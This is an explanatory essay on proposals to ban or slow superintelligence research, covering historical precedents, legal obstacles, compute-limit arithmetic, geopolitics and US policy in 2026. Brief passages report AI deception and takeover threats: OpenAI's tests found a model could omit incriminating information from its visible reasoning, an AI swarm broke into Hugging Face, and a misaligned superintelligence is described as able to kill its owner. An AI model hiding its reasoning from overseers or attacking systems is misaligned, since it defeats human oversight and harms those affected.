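Under the "born secret" rule of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies in the wartime American project. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a bomb without access to secrets, and within three years they had a credible design.

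Secrecy has probably slowed the spread of more advanced nuclear weapon designs, but the greatest obstacle for most countries has been getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large, conspicuous plants. Chips are a similar obstacle in AI, but better algorithms can greatly reduce the number a developer needs, whereas a nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium however good its design. Rules restricting knowledge would therefore have to achieve more in AI than they have in nuclear weapons.

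Biologists have restricted their own research. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The following February, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, and ruled out a few, such as copying genes for powerful toxins. The US government made similar rules a condition of its research grants in 1976. It began to relax them within three years, as the feared accidents did not happen, and by 1982 patients could buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

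Asilomar shows that scientists can stop their research when they share a fear about it. But the general pause lasted only about seven months, and biologists could test the danger with harmless organisms in sealed laboratories. MIRI's ban might last for decades, and no experiment on weak AI can fully show whether a superintelligence would be safe.

The attempt to control cryptography lasted longer and met more resistance. Until 1996, the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon, so exporting it required a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Investigators investigated him for three years but brought no charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, since the government did not stop the export of printed pages.

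The rules had more effect on companies, whose products they weakened for years. Netscape gave most foreign users of its web browser weak encryption, with about a trillion possible keys, and in 1995 a French student broke one message in eight days. The controls had failed to contain knowledge of encryption, and the government lifted most of them in 2000.

The restrictions on cryptography support part of MIRI's case, because companies mostly obeyed them, and companies have most of the AI chips. But they also show how a restriction fails when determined individuals can copy what is banned for free and many experts think they are right to do so. A research ban would need experts to take the opposite view, which is why Scher and colleagues hope a ban would make dangerous AI research socially unacceptable.

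### Freedom of speech

A ban on publishing research would face a constitutional challenge in the United States. American courts strongly presume that the government may not impose prior restraint, which means stopping a publication in advance. A treaty would not solve this problem, because the Supreme Court held in 1957 that treaties can't override constitutional rights.

In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren blocked the article, reasoning that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear annihilation, while wrongly blocking it would only limit the magazine's freedom to publish. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information. The government dropped the case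 before an appeal court could rule, and the magazine published the article.

Warren weighed the risks much as MIRI does, and his decision suggests that a court might accept a ban if the danger is great enough. But no higher court has decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional, and the injunction became pointless as soon as someone else published.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, challenged the cryptography rules in 1995 after the government told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A district court held that computer code is speech, and in 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court then withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeal court held, in a different case, that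 the First Amendment protects computer code.

A paper about training neural networks looks more like Bernstein's program than like Morland's article. It contains mathematics and code with many harmless uses, and any catastrophe would depend on what many other people did later. A government would have its best chance of suppressing a paper if the paper described a major breakthrough, because it could then point to a specific danger. It would have a much weaker case against a paper on making training 4% faster, although much of the steady progress comes from such methods.

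Proponents can avoid part of the problem. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could begin by restricting funding as well as publication, and a government has more freedom to refuse a grant than to forbid a paper. Leading companies already keep many of their training methods secret, so a ban on publishing would change less now than it would have in 2017. It would most affect universities and companies that release open models.

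### Academic freedom

For universities, the ban on teaching and supervising may be worse than the ban on publishing. A professor could face punishment for advising a student whose project moved into a prohibited area, and the draft does not say whether a course could cover methods already in textbooks. Researchers who face prison for crossing a boundary they are unsure of will probably also avoid legal topics near it. Scher and colleagues think penalties may need to be severe. In a footnote, they suggest that countries might consider extending the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

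Review before publication could reduce the uncertainty. Scher proposes that high-risk researchers register their plans in advance and submit their results before they publish. Similarly, universities already require a board to approve plans for experiments on people. But those boards judge whether a study could hurt its participants, while an AI board would have to predict what other people might do with an idea. Scher accepts that such predictions are difficult.

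Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but defend it as necessary. They hope to keep the damage outside AI negligible, even if the restrictions within AI have to be fairly broad. A country can strongly protect research and still prohibit some of it. Germany's constitution guarantees freedom of research, but a 1990 law makes it a crime to create human embryos for research. That law forbids specific acts that a scientist can recognise beforehand, whereas Article VIII's restrictions often depend on how useful a discovery turns out to be.

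### Surveillance

Scher warns that governments could also use the checks on researchers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. In a country that already watches its scientists, a treaty would give the authorities an internationally approved reason to keep watching them. Besides interviews and auditors, Scher's list of checks includes monitoring software on work computers, secure offices without personal phones, lie detectors and sting operations. He gives the last three low priority and notes that lie detectors have not been shown to be reliable for screening.

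Scher and colleagues reply that building superintelligence carries a much greater risk of tyranny. They argue that if a private company succeeded in controlling a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power. They propose limiting abuse of the treaty by defining the new powers narrowly, sharing control among countries and opening the system to more outside scrutiny. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research.

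MIRI's comparison is a good answer to someone who would let companies build superintelligence without restriction, but a weaker one to someone who wants to limit large training runs and leave researchers alone, because that person is also trying to prevent the concentration of power. To persuade the second person, MIRI has to show that hardware limits would fail without the research ban. Its examples make this plausible in the long run but do not show how soon the limits would fail.

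The people under surveillance might also change. If AI systems did most AI research, governments could monitor individual scientists less and the systems more. Scher notes that monitoring machines raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But one of his proposals is to scan all user requests to AI models, and the answers, for signs of restricted research. Companies already scan requests for some dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Extending this to AI research, with outside inspectors checking that it happened everywhere, could spare a few thousand researchers some intrusion but reduce the privacy of everyone who uses a chatbot.

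## Whether a ban would hold, and what it would cost

A limit on training computation weakens as researchers find more efficient methods. Estimates of the improvement range from threefold to 60-fold a year, so the same limit might last four years at the lowest estimate and barely a year at the highest.

### How long a limit on computation lasts

Suppose that training a dangerous system takes 100 times as much computation as the law allows. If better methods divide the amount needed by g each year, the margin is gone after

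t = ln 100 / ln g

years. At a threefold rate this is 4.61 / 1.10, or about 4.2 years.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Research at today's pace | Experiments get a tenth of today's computation | Research at a tenth of today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 12 years | 42 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 7.2 years | 26 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 4.7 years | 17 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 3.2 years | 11 years |

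The figures for today's pace assume that the limit doesn't affect research, but it probably would. By the formula that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, cutting the computation for experiments tenfold while keeping the same staff would slow research to about 35% of today's pace. At the threefold rate, the margin would then last 12 years instead of 4.2, though nobody has tested the formula on such a large cut. AI could also speed research up. If it made research 1.9 times as fast, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, the 4.2-year margin would shrink to 2.2 years.

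The rate may also change over time, because the 16-fold and 60-fold rates apply to developers who are catching up with a leader. MIRI's treaty would leave today's best models in use, so developers could keep copying them. The largest published estimate of the compute used in a training run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the treaty's limit. At those rates, a model trained within the limit could match the model from that run after 1.5 to 2.2 years of unrestricted research. After that, developers would have no leader to copy, so the slower rates are a better guide.

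Nobody knows the true margin for AGI. Each extra factor of ten adds 2.1 years at the threefold rate, but only about seven months at the 60-fold rate.

Regulators could keep lowering the limit, as the American bill allows its new department to do every year. If they started at 10^25 FLOP and methods improved threefold a year, the limit would have to fall below the computation used to train Chinchilla, a 2022 model, within three years. A ban on a capability keeps the same definition however little computation a system uses, but it gets harder to enforce because more people become able to break it.

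### What each ban does if neural networks are the main route, and if they are not

A ban can delay AGI, divert developers to a method it doesn't cover, or make no difference. The outcome depends on which route would have led to AGI without the ban.

| | Ban on the method | Ban on scale | Ban on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks are the main route | AGI is delayed, perhaps by decades. Developers turn to rival methods. Hand-written systems would be easier to inspect, but brain emulations would not. | AGI is delayed until better methods use up the margin. Developers turn to smaller, more efficient networks, which are no safer and are easier to hide. | AGI is delayed for as long as tests catch the capability in time. Developers gain nothing by changing methods. |
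| Another method is the main route | AGI is unaffected, or arrives sooner if money moves to the method that works. It is probably harder to inspect than a language model, unless it uses explicit rules. | AGI is unaffected if the other method needs little computation, and delayed if it needs a lot. Any diversion is towards cheap methods, which are harder to police. | AGI is delayed, provided that tests designed for language models also work on the new kind of system. |

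Only the ban on capability has the same aim in both rows, and it depends on tests that regulators don't yet have. The ban on neural networks does worst if they aren't the main route to AGI, because it would then take away medical scanners and speech recognition without stopping AGI.

A forecaster who expects AGI in 2035 might put the chance that it won't be a neural network at about 15%, assuming no ban. A ban that shifted money and engineers to rival methods would make one of them more likely to succeed, though probably much later than a neural network would have.

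The wording of a ban also matters. If Byrnes is right about brain-like AGI, a ban on neural networks would cover it, but a ban based only on scale would not.

### What people would lose

The main drawback of a successful ban is losing whatever more capable AI would have done for people in the meantime. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti in the magazine Persuasion, argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. The same systems that could design a deadly virus might design a universal vaccine, and AI might help against asteroid strikes, runaway climate change and the collapse of food supplies. The article supports government standards and testing but argues that a ban could block the tools people need to survive.

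In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

We can roughly compare the deaths a delay would allow with those it might prevent. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean 60 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, a 0.75% chance of extinction means the same number of expected deaths. Counting only deaths, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AGI would prevent half of all deaths, that threshold rises to 3.75 points.

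The calculation counts only people alive today and assumes that AGI would start saving lives at once. It also assumes that the ban works. A ban that diverted developers to another method could lead to just as many deaths without reducing the risk.

Supporters of a ban reply that most of these benefits don't require superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would keep existing models in use and encourage specialised systems for medicine and science. This is a good answer for a vaccine that a specialised system could design, but not if the hardest diseases need the general research ability that the treaty forbids. Nobody can say yet which diseases those are.

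The reply in Persuasion also denies that the danger is real. Its author expects self-improvement to level off, as nearly every real process does. That is probably true, but it may level off far above human ability. The author adds that anyone can follow a chatbot's deliberations by reading its displayed reasoning. OpenAI's own tests of Astra weaken this point, since the model could leave incriminating information out of that reasoning.

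Investors would also lose a great deal of money. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compares AI with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which governments agreed in 1987 to phase out. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion, and he guesses that the AI industry is about 30 times larger. Anthropic alone raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. A ban would meet far more resistance than the ozone treaty did because so many people now own part of the industry.

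### Who would hold the power

A ban on new training would also protect the companies that are already ahead. Under MIRI's treaty, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep running their leading models, while nobody could legally train a competing model of the same size. The United States and China would control the council that decides on changes. Countries without a leading developer would have to accept both arrangements, perhaps for decades.

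Scher and colleagues concede that inspections might leak sensitive information, but they argue that a race carries a greater risk of tyranny than a treaty does. That argument holds if the race would end in a superintelligence that someone controls. Today's models give their owners a valuable product but not power over governments, and a legislature could regulate prices or access as it does for other monopolies. Surveillance powers are harder to take back, so the risk from a treaty depends heavily on how narrowly its first version defines them.

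### Rival states

Amodei's first reason for rejecting a pause is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. MIRI accepts part of this. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimate that an agreement binding only the United States and China would last a couple of years, until the next country caught up with today's leaders. They don't know how long it would then take to reach superintelligence.

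The estimate fits what the companies say. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says he believes the American lead is longer, especially if China has to advance the field itself instead of following others.

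Whether two rivals can agree to stop depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. Suppose a government gives a score of 0 to a world where both sides stop, +1 to winning a race, −1 to losing it and −10 to a catastrophe that ruins both sides. Let p be the chance that superintelligence causes the catastrophe. If the rival stops, continuing is worth

(1 − p) × 1 − 10p = 1 − 11p,

which is above zero only if p is less than about 9%. If the rival continues, the government does better by continuing too, because the catastrophe may come either way and it would rather win than lose.

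A government that puts the risk below 9% will therefore want to cheat on any agreement. One that puts it above 9% will want to stop as long as its rival really does, so it needs reliable inspections more than promises. If the catastrophe scores −100, the dividing line drops to 1%. The scores are invented, but they show why campaigners work so hard to persuade governments that the danger is real. Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, makes this case in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, arguing that the leaders of an arms race could lose control of their own military systems. Scher makes a similar point by contrasting nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage, with a misaligned superintelligence, which would kill its owner as well.

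Hunt also reports that Hassabis said at Davos he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. Amodei has not said whether he would support one on those terms. He calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, and Mowshowitz wants him to address feasibility and desirability separately. The worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves them out, while Amodei's other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that developers can build it safely, would still apply if everyone joined.

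The United States can extend its lead by restricting China's access to chips, but its policy has been inconsistent. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. If each chip matched an H100, together they could in principle repeat the largest known training run in about a week. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of those chips. Leaders of both parties in the House now support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

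### Secret projects

An agreement that included China would still have to deal with projects that governments hide, especially in data centres too small for inspectors to find easily. These small sites become more dangerous as methods improve. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s, which needs a little over a megawatt, would take 3.2 years to perform 10^26 FLOP at half capacity. If methods improve threefold a year and the owners wait three years before starting, they could get the same result in about 43 days, which would leave inspectors weeks rather than years to detect the activity.

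MIRI's treaty also leaves the world's chips intact so that people can keep using current AI. A country that openly broke the treaty could therefore start a large training run quickly. Scher and colleagues say that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, which would give others time to intervene. They chose the more permissive plan because they thought it balanced benefits and drawbacks better.

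Intervention could be very dangerous, since attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war. The treaty begins with diplomacy and sanctions but lets countries escalate to other ways of disrupting a project, and Scher's list of possible measures includes destroying infrastructure. Supporters hope the threat of intervention would be enough, as threats have mostly been between nuclear powers, but nobody has tried to deter a project that looks like an ordinary warehouse.

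### What happens when a ban ends

A temporary ban can store up progress and release it all at once. Suppose a ban on large training runs lasts five years while research continues at the threefold rate, and computation keeps halving in price every two and a half years, as Cotra expected. By the end, methods are 3^5 = 243 times as efficient and computation is four times as cheap. A developer with the same budget as before could immediately train a model with

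243 × 4 ≈ 970 times

as much effective computation as the last one. In a normal year, the combined growth of computation and better methods is about 13.5-fold.

A 970-fold jump equals 2.6 years of ordinary progress, so the five-year ban would delay AI by only 2.4 years. It would also end with a larger step between successive models than developers have ever taken. Researchers would have had five years to study the old models but no experience with any models between the old and the new, which is the situation MIRI fears most.

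If the ban also cut research to a tenth of its present pace, the stored improvement in methods would be only 3^0.5, or 1.7-fold. Combined with cheaper computation, this would produce a jump of about sevenfold, which is less than a normal year's growth. Limiting this jump is a better argument for restricting research than many of those in MIRI's draft, because it applies even if nobody cheats.

Governments could also release the backlog slowly. A 970-fold increase is about ten doublings, and regulators could require tests after each one. Scher and colleagues suggest that a single, internationally monitored project might resume development after the halt. Either plan would require keeping the inspectors after the ban formally ends, when companies will have the strongest reasons to hurry.

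### Pacing instead of stopping

Several heads of AI companies would rather slow down than stop. In his September essay, Amodei linked his aim to the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" and set out three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

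Amodei says a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to show the problems that matter. Now that models can deceive and attack, he thinks a slowdown of even one or two years could greatly reduce the risk. He also fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm like the one that broke into Hugging Face could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

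On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside companies. To limit how fast AI improves AI, it would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to make its successors more capable. Government could pace the most advanced models and block any that reached a dangerous level of ability without matching improvements in safety.

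Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. It also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* adds that the company used the delay to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

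Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much time these measures would buy. He works at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. His figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
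| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week pause in pretraining would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Most of the six weeks is made up because research continues during the pause. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Amodei himself expects smaller experiments to make up some of the lost time. A ban would face the same problem of catch-up on a much larger scale.

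Outsiders also have to take the delay on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Its author accepts that there was some delay, because the company had already disclosed one of more than a month in its prospectus in October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The 14-day rule exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what counts. Mowshowitz adds that the embedded evaluators have not received the full access that companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

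A company can start voluntary measures at once, without waiting for a treaty. These measures also let researchers test whether a waiting period works before a legislature writes it into law. But a company that slows down alone risks losing customers to one that doesn't, as Amodei acknowledges when he calls for legislation.

### The American government's position in December 2026

President Trump opposes compulsory limits. In mid-September he dismissed calls for a slowdown, saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. Two weeks later he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary,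 and no court can enforce it. On the day of the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

The administration has also opposed much weaker rules than a ban. A Republican bill in Utah would have required developers of models above 10^26 operations to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, and the bill died there (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). An executive order from December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can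 Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

Federal policy is making it easier to build the hardware. On 3 December 2026, Trump signed a law to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure. According to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*, the administration expects the law to allow more data centres and presents it as a way to compete with China.

Congress may take a different view starting in January, when Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, so that it would override only weaker state laws and require companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build AI. Even this version would not cap training. To pass a cap over Trump's veto, Democrats would need about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

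The White House has agreed to a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is a modest step, but any agreement on a ban would need the same channels.

### Does slowing down reduce the danger?

Supporters of a ban reject pacing as a solution. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand". He wants a coalition of strong countries to prohibit superintelligence at home and use their control of chips, backed by deterrence, to stop anyone else from building it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges these countries to act without waiting for another warning.

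Whether he is right depends on how fast safety research progresses. Suppose a superintelligence built today would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each year of delay lets researchers remove a fixed share of the remaining risk. The table gives the risk at the end of the delay.

| Share of risk removed each year | 2-year delay | 5-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
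| 10% | 16% | 12% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 10% | 3.4% | Under 0.1% |

If researchers make no progress, Miotti is right that a delay doesn't help. But in that case a long moratorium doesn't help either, and only a permanent ban would. Amodei's claim that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk requires a rate near 30%. Scher and colleagues say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough, which is closer to the 10% row. Lifland also thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and he concludes that the United States should pause now and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed.

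Miotti's complaint is more accurate about the measures on offer in December 2026 than about pacing in general. Lifland's highest estimate of the delay from the 60- to 90-day wait is five months. If each year of delay reduced risk by a relative 10%, five months would lower a 20% risk to 19%. If each year reduced it by a relative 30%, five months would lower it to 17%.
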